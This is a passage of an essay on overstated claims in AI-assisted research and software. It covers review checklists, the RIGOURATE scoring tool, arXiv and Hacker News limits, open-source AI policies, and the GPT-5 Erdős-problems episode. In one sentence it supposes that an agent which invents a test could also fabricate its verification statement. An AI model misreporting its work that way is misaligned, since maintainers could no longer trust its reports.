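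Authors sometimes have to narrow a claim after publication. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic compounds, became known for having "discovered 43 new materials". After a correction in *Nature* and further discussion, Li suggests saying instead that it "demonstrated an automated workflow for proposing, synthesizing, and characterizing inorganic target compounds". Any claim to new materials would then depend on identifying the compounds correctly, checking them against databases and getting an independent review. The robot's experiments alone could not show that a compound was new, because that also depends on what other people had already made.

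NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has authors assess their own claims using its *Paper Checklist*, which is more explicit about breadth than TMLR's criteria. Claims should match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize", and authors may mention aspirational goals if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve them. But an author who believes an oversold claim will probably answer "yes" to this item. In its 2026 guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS invites reviewers to use the checklist and tells them that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. This gives authors less reason to hide a weakness, but reviewers still have to notice the claims that authors wrongly approved.

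NeurIPS (2026) also added a "Concept & Feasibility" category to its 2026 main track, for highly novel ideas "with scope beyond what can be validated in a single paper". Reviewers can tell from the category, rather as they could from the label "conjecture", that part of the idea's scope is untested.

### Checking a claim step by step

An author or reviewer can check the breadth of a paper's claims in five steps:

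1. List the claims, including any that the title, figures or name of the system imply.
2. Write down the scope of each claim.
3. Find the evidence for it.
4. Name the cases within its scope that nobody tested.
5. Test those cases, give a reason to expect the same result in them, or narrow the claim.

One of Li's examples is the claim "The AI Scientist autonomously performs scientific discovery". The system comes up with machine-learning ideas, writes code, runs experiments, drafts papers and reviews them. One of its papers scored above the average acceptance threshold in the first round of review for a workshop at a leading conference. The system's developers noted that the workshop had a lower bar than the main conference.

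The table applies the second, third and fourth steps to each part of the sentence.

| Wording | Scope | Evidence | Untested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "autonomously" | Research without human help | The system went from idea to paper in a restricted computational setting | Research outside that setting |
| "performs" | What the system does whenever someone runs it | One paper passed the workshop's threshold | How often its papers would do so |
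| "scientific" | All sciences | Machine-learning experiments | Laboratory and field research |
| "discovery" | New knowledge that holds up | Reviewers' scores | Whether other researchers can reproduce the findings |

To support the original claim, independent researchers could reproduce the system's findings and test it in other sciences. An argument could also support part of the claim. Simulation studies resemble machine learning in having cheap experiments and quick results, which gives some reason to expect the system to work there too. This argument doesn't extend to chemistry, where a robot has to handle real samples and the measurements are noisy.

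Li instead narrows the claim to say that the system automates "substantial portions of machine-learning research artifact generation" (ideas, code, figures and papers) and can produce workshop-level papers in constrained settings. This keeps the system's main achievement, carrying out so many steps of a research project. The claim could be narrower still, because it uses the plural "papers" when the evidence is that one paper passed. A careful author would add how many the team submitted.

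The revision also keeps the system's name, so a reader who sees only "The AI Scientist" may still infer the original claim. Li distinguishes a paper's literal claims from those implied by its title, figures or publicity, and argues that authors need evidence for both.

Li arranges claims on a seven-level ladder to help authors match their wording to their evidence. The levels run from an AI system having proposed a plausible candidate to a finding being ready for use as a drug, material or piece of engineering. For example, Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that suggests hypotheses, proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). In laboratory tests guided by experts, selected candidates worked against specific cell lines. That evidence supports a claim several levels below "Co-Scientist discovered new AML treatments", which belongs near the top of the ladder.

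The ladder lets reviewers spot a large mismatch quickly, but it ranks different qualities on a single scale. It places causal claims one level below claims that hold across many conditions, yet an experiment can establish a cause in a single strain of mouse, and a correlation can hold in every country without anyone knowing its cause. Reviewers can avoid this problem by writing down the scope separately, as in the second step.

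### Scoring claims automatically

Checking every claim in a paper this way takes time. James and colleagues built RIGOURATE to automate part of the work. It searches the body of a paper for evidence related to a claim, then scores how far the claim exceeds that evidence.

The training and test data came from 872 papers from two machine-learning conferences. A panel of eight language models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions, and selected the passages, tables and figures that supported them. The models then scored how overstated each claim was, from 0 to 1, first using only the paper and then adding each of its peer reviews in turn, so that experts' criticisms could influence the result. Adding a review raised 51.0% of the scores and lowered 32.6%, but the average increase was only 0.028.

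Two PhD-level evaluators rated 30 of the claims with their evidence. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic ones (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62), but the check covered less than 0.3% of the claims.

James and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the concordance correlation coefficient. If *x* is a model's score for a claim and *y* is the average score from the panel, then

CCC = 2*s*ₓᵧ / (*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²),

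where *s*ₓᵧ is the covariance of the two sets of scores, *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² are their variances, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their means. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Ordinary correlation would also be perfect if a model scored every claim 0.3 too high, but the last term in the denominator penalises that.

The best model, a small Qwen3 model, reached 0.578 after training on the new data, up from 0.323. Without the images of figures and tables, it reached 0.529. Its scores differed from the panel's by 0.153 on average. In the earlier demonstration, the same model scored four wordings of one claim at 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.85. An error of 0.15 could easily reverse the order of the first two, but it wouldn't make the first look worse than the last.

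These figures measure agreement with the panel, so a model that makes the same mistakes as the panel could still score well. The tests also gave the model the evidence the panel had selected, but in practice RIGOURATE would have to find that evidence itself. In a separate test, the best search model's top 20 passages contained only about 48% of the relevant evidence on average. A claim can look overstated only because the search missed the experiment that supports it.

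RIGOURATE compares a claim only with the rest of the same paper, so it can't detect invented experiments. James and colleagues kept only papers that every reviewer gave the same overall score. This makes the data more consistent but leaves out papers that divided reviewers, where a second opinion might be most useful. James and colleagues recommend treating a high RIGOURATE score as a prompt for closer human review, not as a reason to reject a paper.

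An author might also lower the score by adding hedges without narrowing the claim, although AI reviewers tend to prefer confident wording.

### "AI" as the subject of the conclusion

Overgeneralisation is common in papers by human authors too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested named language models in areas such as medicine, law, education and coding. Nearly all were published between January 2022 and April 2026. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested.

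A language model labelled the abstracts. To correct for its mistakes, Gringras and Salahshoor independently coded a sample of papers, and another language model settled their disagreements. They then replaced each label with the probability that an abstract with that label generalised. Of the 231 papers both researchers coded, 53.2% generalised, close to the corrected estimate. In the uncorrected labels, the odds of a general conclusion rose by a factor of 1.23 a year, a rate that doubles them in a little over three years.

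In a hypothetical example, a study tests the small model GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The study did not test any stronger model, or the same model with web search. The author can narrow the claim by replacing "LLMs" with the model's name and listing the settings.

The details that papers omit often matter. Gringras and Salahshoor used an index by Epoch AI to compare the models in each paper with the most capable one available when the tests took place. In the median paper, the main model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers didn't say when the tests took place, so the researchers usually had to assume a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and had a score for the model, the median gap was 3.52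 points. The typical paper probably tested an outdated model, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

A paper that tests many leading models supports a general conclusion better than one that tests a single small model. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they didn't test whether any abstract was wrong, so the 52.5% is the share of abstracts whose wording requires the fourth step of the procedure. The share that oversold their results may be much smaller.

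Fewer papers had problems under a stricter measure, which counted only papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind, used minimal settings or left out important ones, drew a general conclusion and made no comparison with people. Of the 8,921 papers in which Gringras and Salahshoor expected a human comparison, 8.9% met all of these conditions.

Researchers may have used language models to write or polish their abstracts, so the study isn't a clean measure of how people write without AI. It still suggests that peer review often leaves overly general wording in place, since the collection includes peer-reviewed papers as well as preprints.

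### Confirming what software does

At the Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), reviewers install a program and try it. The JOSS *Review checklist* requires them to confirm the software's functional claims and any claims about its performance. If the authors make no performance claims, the reviewer ticks that box. As at TMLR, authors can therefore remove an untested claim, such as that a library is "100 times faster", and still publish the software.

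JOSS's *Review criteria* require an objective way to check that the software works, preferably automated tests. They don't specify how varied the inputs must be, so a reviewer could run the parser's forty tests and tick the box for functional claims without trying a version 3 file. Reviewers at pyOpenSci, a community that reviews scientific Python software, come closer to checking scope because they consider whether the tests cover a reasonable range of inputs and conditions.

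JOSS also checks claims of importance. Authors must compare their software with commonly used alternatives and give evidence of its value to research, such as publications that used it, outside users or reproducible benchmark results. The evidence must be "compelling and specific, not aspirational", so predictions of future use alone don't qualify.

### Rules about effort and origin

JOSS changed its rules in January 2026, but an earlier version of its *Review checklist* already included the items on functional and performance claims. Most of the changes concern how the software was developed. Smith explained in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that the journal used to look for roughly three months of developer time as a sign of scholarly effort. Developers can now generate a comparable amount of code in three days, or even three hours.

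JOSS now requires software developed in private to have at least six months of public history before submission, with releases and public issues or pull requests. If a reviewer finds that a project became public only days before submission, the editor can reject it without a full review. Authors must also disclose which AI tools they used and where, and affirm that people checked the output and made the main design decisions. JOSS treats an inaccurate disclosure as an ethical violation and may notify the author's institution.

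Smith presents the changes as a move away from proxies for effort and towards evidence of impact, design and good practice. The required evidence of impact fits that description, but six months of history is still partly a proxy for effort. A developer could publish the parser, fix a few small bugs and wait six months without making the parser any more general. Public development can still help reviewers indirectly, because someone using the parser during those months may try a version 3 file and report that the parser crashes.

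rOpenSci, another community that reviews research software, decided not to change its scope. In rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI*, it explains that authors often ask for feedback on early-stage software, which a requirement for a long history would exclude. It also expects its usual long exchanges between authors and reviewers to cover much of what JOSS's new criteria emphasise. Authors who use AI must describe how they used it and confirm that they have carefully reviewed the output. Editors may also consider whether people contributed enough to a package to make it worth reviewing, because rOpenSci doesn't want its volunteers to become a checking service for generated code.

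Disclosing where code came from can help reviewers decide what to test. In one of rOpenSci's examples, the authors state that they used a language model to write an algorithm in C because they don't know C well. A reviewer could look more closely at the tests for that part. The statement is not evidence of which inputs the algorithm can handle, and code written entirely by hand could have the same gaps.

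Recent rules at the preprint site arXiv mostly address carelessness and the number of submissions. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the site's computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers, especially those without new results, "fast and easy to write". According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

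This rule leaves the checking to other reviewers, who may not test a paper's claims for breadth. It also doesn't apply to papers that report new research. A research paper that calls a parser "general" after tests on one version therefore doesn't have to wait for a journal or conference, even though a position paper with modest, well-supported claims does.

In May 2026, arXiv clarified its penalty for careless use of AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, wrote in a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026) that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Such evidence includes citations to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale,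 according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

The policy also covers "misleading content", which could include an oversold conclusion. But it would be hard to prove from the conclusion alone that nobody had checked it, because people who read their drafts carefully also overstate their results. In practice, the penalty is much better suited to fabrication and obvious errors.

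arXiv's latest change, from 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions a month and three active at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to volunteer moderators' time, when researchers with AI tools can now finish sound work much faster. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

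Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000. The total might have grown more without the server's limit on submissions per author. But the limit applies regardless of how strong a paper's evidence is. A researcher with three well-supported papers has to hold one back until the next month, while someone with a single oversold paper can submit it at once.

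## How forums, open-source projects and mathematicians have responded

Most software and much writing never go through formal review. People post their work on a forum, send it to a project or announce it on social media, and volunteers deal with it. The volunteers' rules can limit the number of submissions, restrict the use of AI, or restrict what a submission claims. Only a rule about claims would give the parser's developer a reason to change "general" to "version 2" in the README, because a limit on submissions would delay the README and a ban on AI would exclude it with either wording.

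### Generated projects on Hacker News

On Hacker News, people use the Show HN category to present things they have made for others to try. In early 2026 the site's moderator, dang, wrote that users were submitting many generated projects, "often with nothing more than a generated repo [code repository] with a generated readme". According to dang, these posts were overwhelming the site with noise, and most weren't very interesting. But dang didn't want to exclude them, because some were good and there was nothing wrong with more people making and sharing things. Dang also thought it was "foolish to fight the future" and saw no obvious way to keep the posts out.

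*Is Show HN Dead?* (Cnops, 2026) presents data that a developer collected after their own project quickly dropped off the first page. In January 2026 there were about 4,800 Show HN posts, or roughly 155 a day, and they made up 15.2% of all stories on the site. Of these posts, 37.2% never rose above the one point that every post starts with, compared with 26.2% of other stories. Show HN posts used to do better than the rest. At busy times a post now stayed on the first page for about 2.9 hours, and the average post drew 3.1 comments.

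These figures measure attention. If the number of posts doubles but the total number of votes stays the same, the average post gets half as many votes, even if the projects are as good as before. A low score also isn't evidence that a description oversells its project, since many readers will never have opened the post.

*Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns* describes an attempt to detect AI-designed pages instead. A program checked about 1,000 project pages for 16 features that designers associate with AI, such as purple colour schemes and cards with a coloured border. After a manual check, the developer put the false positives at perhaps 5% to 10%, and called the style "just uninspired" rather than bad. A page with all 16 features could still describe its software accurately.

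One of the many remedies users proposed was to make submitters share their prompts. dang favoured this for a while, considering the prompts the real source and the generated code only their output. Readers of a full session log could see, for example, that an agent had tried forty files, all in version 2. The user selridge pointed out that a large project can involve thousands of prompts to hundreds of agents, and compared the request to asking for every conversation between two engineers. dang conceded that this might be too much to ask of submitters and too hard for readers to understand.

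Another proposal came closer to checking claims. In reply to dang, the user gwern suggested that submitters distil their work into a prompt and documentation from which a model could build a similar program. If people lied about this, the site could require someone else to run the prompts and find the result "reasonably useful and as advertised". That would catch a program that doesn't run, but it would catch a false claim that a program is "general" only if the other person tried files the program can't handle.

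Hacker News chose to limit the volume of Show HN posts. Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) reports that dang was discussing the idea on 9 March, in a popular thread that asked for limits on new accounts. *Daily Intelligence Recap* (Agent_Asof, 2026), an automated digest, quotes dang's reply that the site would "at least restrict Show HNs for a while". Submissions dipped that month, which dang linked to a new page that the site showed to newer accounts. In *We're temporarily restricting Show HNs because of an influx*, a new user, cskilbeck, complained of spending 20 minutes on a post before learning of the limit.

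The limit depends on the account, so an established user can still oversell a parser as "general", while a newcomer with an accurate README may have to wait. The limit probably reduces the number of oversold projects that readers see, but only by reducing the total number of projects.

### "Production-ready", with or without AI

In *Tell HN*, brodo describes looking for a networking library for the Zig programming language and finding one whose README contained the claims "PRODUCTION READY!" and "Ultra-high performance". The same developer had published many other projects, including a database, a scripting language and a compression library. brodo looked through the code, judged all of it to be AI output that didn't work, and asked whether GitHub needed a button for reporting fake projects.

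A user called denuoweb objected that the complaint was really about the label, and asked what would meaningfully change if someone had written the library by hand and still called it "production-ready".

denuoweb is right about the label. Without evidence that it is fit for real use, a hand-written library deserves the label no more than an AI-written one does. brodo's more serious charge, that the code doesn't work, doesn't depend on who wrote it either. The post didn't include a failed build or a failing test, either of which would have supported that charge better than the remark that the README "reeks of AI".

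Whether AI was used still matters to a reader deciding what to check first. The user jgraham, replying to dang, said that a reasonable-looking program used to imply weeks or months of work, so readers could assume its author understood the problem. Now it can take more effort to find out whether a project is interesting than to generate it. Signs of AI are therefore a fair reason to check a README more closely, though they don't show whether its claims are supported.

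Indirect signs of effort are easy to misread. One reply to brodo suggested that GitHub monitor how much code a developer commits in a given period. But in one of dang's threads, a developer described working privately for years and then combining thousands of commits into a single public one, which would look like a program generated overnight under that test.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

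Open-source projects have mostly responded by writing rules about how contributors may use AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 118 with an AI policy. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them; 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a person to oversee the work.

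A larger study followed in September. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies from the 2,000 most popular repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. This doesn't necessarily mean projects have become more permissive, because the two studies used different samples and categories. The first counted projects that only discourage AI as being against it, but the second didn't necessarily count them as forbidding it.

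Neither study measured whether projects require accurate descriptions. The larger one classified rules on code, communication, bug and security reports, disclosure, accountability and human involvement. A developer could follow all of these rules and still call a parser "general" in a pull request without evidence that it is.

Some individual policies do address descriptions:

- Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* tells contributors to review a model's output before they submit it, including the proposed title and description.
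- PROJ's *AI/LLM tool policy*, for a library that converts map coordinates, requires a description to cover the expected impact and "any open questions or uncertainties". Whether the parser reads version 3 files is such a question.
- Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, for self-driving software, requires contributors to state what they checked and how.
- Apache's *AI POLICY*, from one of the Apache Software Foundation's projects, lists performance claims without reproducible evidence among its concerns, and lets maintainers ask for more tests or benchmarks.

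Autoware's rule seems the most useful against overselling. A contributor can still call a change "general", but the same description must say what was tested, such as "ran 40 files, all version 2", so a maintainer can see that the claim is broader than the tests. The statement takes a minute to write because the contributor already knows what the tests covered. The rule works only if the contributor is honest, and an agent that invents a test can also make up the verification statement.

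Other projects are making similar changes. Half of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked had changed since they were created, and maintainers summarised two of the changes as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission" and "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work" (PRs are pull requests). A contribution can be shown to work and still work in fewer cases than its description implies.

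Maintainers threaten to refuse the work more often than they question its claims. Across the policies, Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against "AI slop", or low-quality generated content. Of these, 91 close pull requests with little or no review, 39 ban or block users, and 26 bar agents that act without supervision. The Ghostty project keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI contributions, which other projects can also use.

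### Wikipedia and LessWrong

Wikipedia's editors maintain a guide called *Signs of AI writing*, and much of it concerns claims of importance. Generated articles tend to attach significance to ordinary facts, for example by calling the founding of a regional statistics office "a pivotal moment". They describe a subject as "a testament to" something or as playing "a vital role", and they add interpretations found in no source. According to the guide, models drift towards what is statistically likely, so they replace unusual, specific details with general praise that makes the subject sound more impressive but could apply to almost anything.

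Wikipedia had rules against this kind of writing long before language models. Its style manual discourages promotional wording and editorialising, and its core policies require a published source for an interpretation. An editor can therefore delete "a pivotal moment" without deciding whether a person or a model wrote it. If a historian has called an event pivotal, the article can say so and name the historian.

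The guide warns that people write this way too, and that the signs may only point to deeper problems, such as claims that the cited sources don't support. An author could use the guide to remove the giveaway phrases but leave the unsupported claims. For the clearest cases, Wikipedia added a rule in August 2025 that lets administrators quickly delete generated pages that nobody appears to have reviewed, based on evidence such as text addressed to the chatbot's user or references that don't exist. Like arXiv's ban, this rule is better at catching carelessness and fabrication than overselling.

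LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, combined all three kinds of rule in its March 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. Authors who used AI to help them write had to spend at least one minute per 50 words and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. They also couldn't include information they hadn't verified or didn't understand.

The last of these comes closest to Grice's maxim about evidence, and it would also apply to writing done without AI. A developer who had tested only version 2 files could not have verified the claim "general". The time requirement is harder to enforce because moderators can't see how long an author spent. An author can also spend 20 minutes polishing a claim without checking it.

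### Ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős and records which have been solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke reported on X that he and Mehtaab Sawhney had used thousands of queries to GPT-5 to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open" on the site. The model had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the solutions. An earlier post by Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had correctly described one such find as a feat of literature search.

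OpenAI staff broadened the claim as they repeated it. Bubeck announced that AI had begun to accelerate science. As evidence, he said that two researchers had found the solutions to ten Erdős problems over a weekend with GPT-5's help. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil and Bubeck deleted their posts. Bubeck also apologised and explained that he had meant finding solutions in the literature, which he still considered valuable because the literature is so hard to search.

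The number ten and the solutions were correct throughout. The confusion began with the word "found", which can mean either locating a proof or devising one. Sellke described the problems as "listed as open", which kept the claim within the evidence. Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which made the claim false. Even if no earlier papers had existed, his claim would have been unsupported, because one person's not knowing of a solution is weak evidence that nobody has published one.

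Terence Tao and other mathematicians now keep a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Its categories distinguish between several achievements that could all be described as "AI solved an Erdős problem". The table lists the main categories in simplified form, with a claim each could support.

| Contribution | A claim it could support |
|---|---|
| An AI system produced a solution, and a later search found no earlier one | "Solved by AI; no earlier solution found so far" |
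| An AI system produced a solution, and a later search found an earlier one | "AI gave a proof of a result already in the literature" |
| People and AI worked out a solution together | "Solved with AI's help", with an account of who did what |
| AI located an existing solution | "AI found a published solution that the site had missed" |
| AI translated a known proof into a form that a computer can check | "AI formalised an existing proof" |

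The record also includes warnings. The problems vary widely in difficulty, and some have stayed open mainly because few people have tried them, so a count of solutions is a poor measure of ability. A literature search can miss an obscure paper, which would move a result from the first row to the second. People report successes more readily than failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the list. A computer-checked proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one Erdős intended.

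AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, so the October episode shows a fault in a claim rather than a limit of the technology. Anyone who took it as evidence that models can only look things up was also generalising too far. Within weeks of the episode, Sawhney and Sellke published their account of the problem for which GPT-5 did supply the key step.

### What the rules cost

Limits on new accounts shut out some of the people a forum would most like to attract. mparas had followed Hacker News for a long time before creating an account to ask for feedback on a project, but the site blocked the submission. Someone replied that there was no blanket ban and that the bar was low, but admitted having no better idea for such cases. While the moderators were still considering what to do, dang noted that a new user's post about AsteroidOS had been on the front page for hours and wrote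 that it would be a bummer to lose posts like that.

Newcomers can meet a low bar by taking part in the forum for a while, so it only delays most of them. Bans and public blacklists are harsher, since a wrong judgement can also affect a contributor in other projects. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether projects can sustain measures like these in the long run.

Rules against AI-written text are hardest on people who write in a second language. Of the 281 policies in the larger study, 78 forbade AI in comments and discussions, twice as many as permitted it. Hacker News also bars generated and AI-edited comments. A post about the rule by usefulposter, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, drew 4,102 points and 1,582 comments within about a day. When dang traced cases of apparently generated text, most of the users had used something like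 a grammar checker and hadn't thought of it as AI editing. dang acknowledged that it is impossible to know for sure, but said the site had to rely on imperfect measures because it was being inundated and its users felt strongly.

Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* gives some idea of how imperfect such measures are. In samples of about 700 comments each, 17.47% of those from new accounts contained long dashes, arrows or similar symbols, compared with 1.83% of recent comments in general. Suppose that people with new accounts use these symbols in 1.83% of their comments too. Their own writing would then account for up to

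1.83 / 17.47 ≈ 0.10,

or about one in ten of the new accounts' comments with such symbols. A moderator who removed them all would be right most of the time and would still silence some people for their punctuation. The share would be higher if newcomers rely more on grammar checkers.

Some projects have gentler rules. The *AI policy* of Home Assistant, a home-automation project, lets contributors translate their comments with AI and suggests including the original text so that maintainers can check the translation. OpenInfra's *AI policy* holds AI-assisted work to the same standard as any other contribution. Under such a rule, non-native writers lose nothing by using AI if their claims are sound.

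But applying the standard takes time. Show HN received 155 posts a day in January. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 26 hours a day, and three times that if each post needed three approvals. gwern predicted that a review queue would fail because nobody wants to provide skilled labour for projects that everyone forgets within a day. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, points out in its policy that models are good at imitating contributors who have put in a lot of effort. Maintainers therefore feel pressure to give the benefit of the doubt, and write more feedback than a submission deserves.

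Small obstacles can save some of that time. Another participant in the discussion with dang described a project whose instructions tell contributors to send pull requests to a particular branch (a separate line of development). The project closes pull requests sent to any other branch, and most people who send low-quality AI work never try again. This takes maintainers almost no effort, but a model may follow written instructions more reliably than a hurried person does, so the rule could end up blocking hurried people rather than low-quality AI work.

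Overselling also leads readers to doubt true claims, but this harm is harder to measure because readers who dismiss a claim usually don't say so. Some commenters suspected that the images of Cursor's browser were fake, though the browser did run once its code would build. After inaccurate announcements that a model had solved an old problem, readers are more skeptical of accurate ones. Mathematicians can partly avoid this by publishing a proof that a computer can check, so that readers don't have to trust the announcement to know the proof is correct. Readers still need a literature search to find out whether the result is new.
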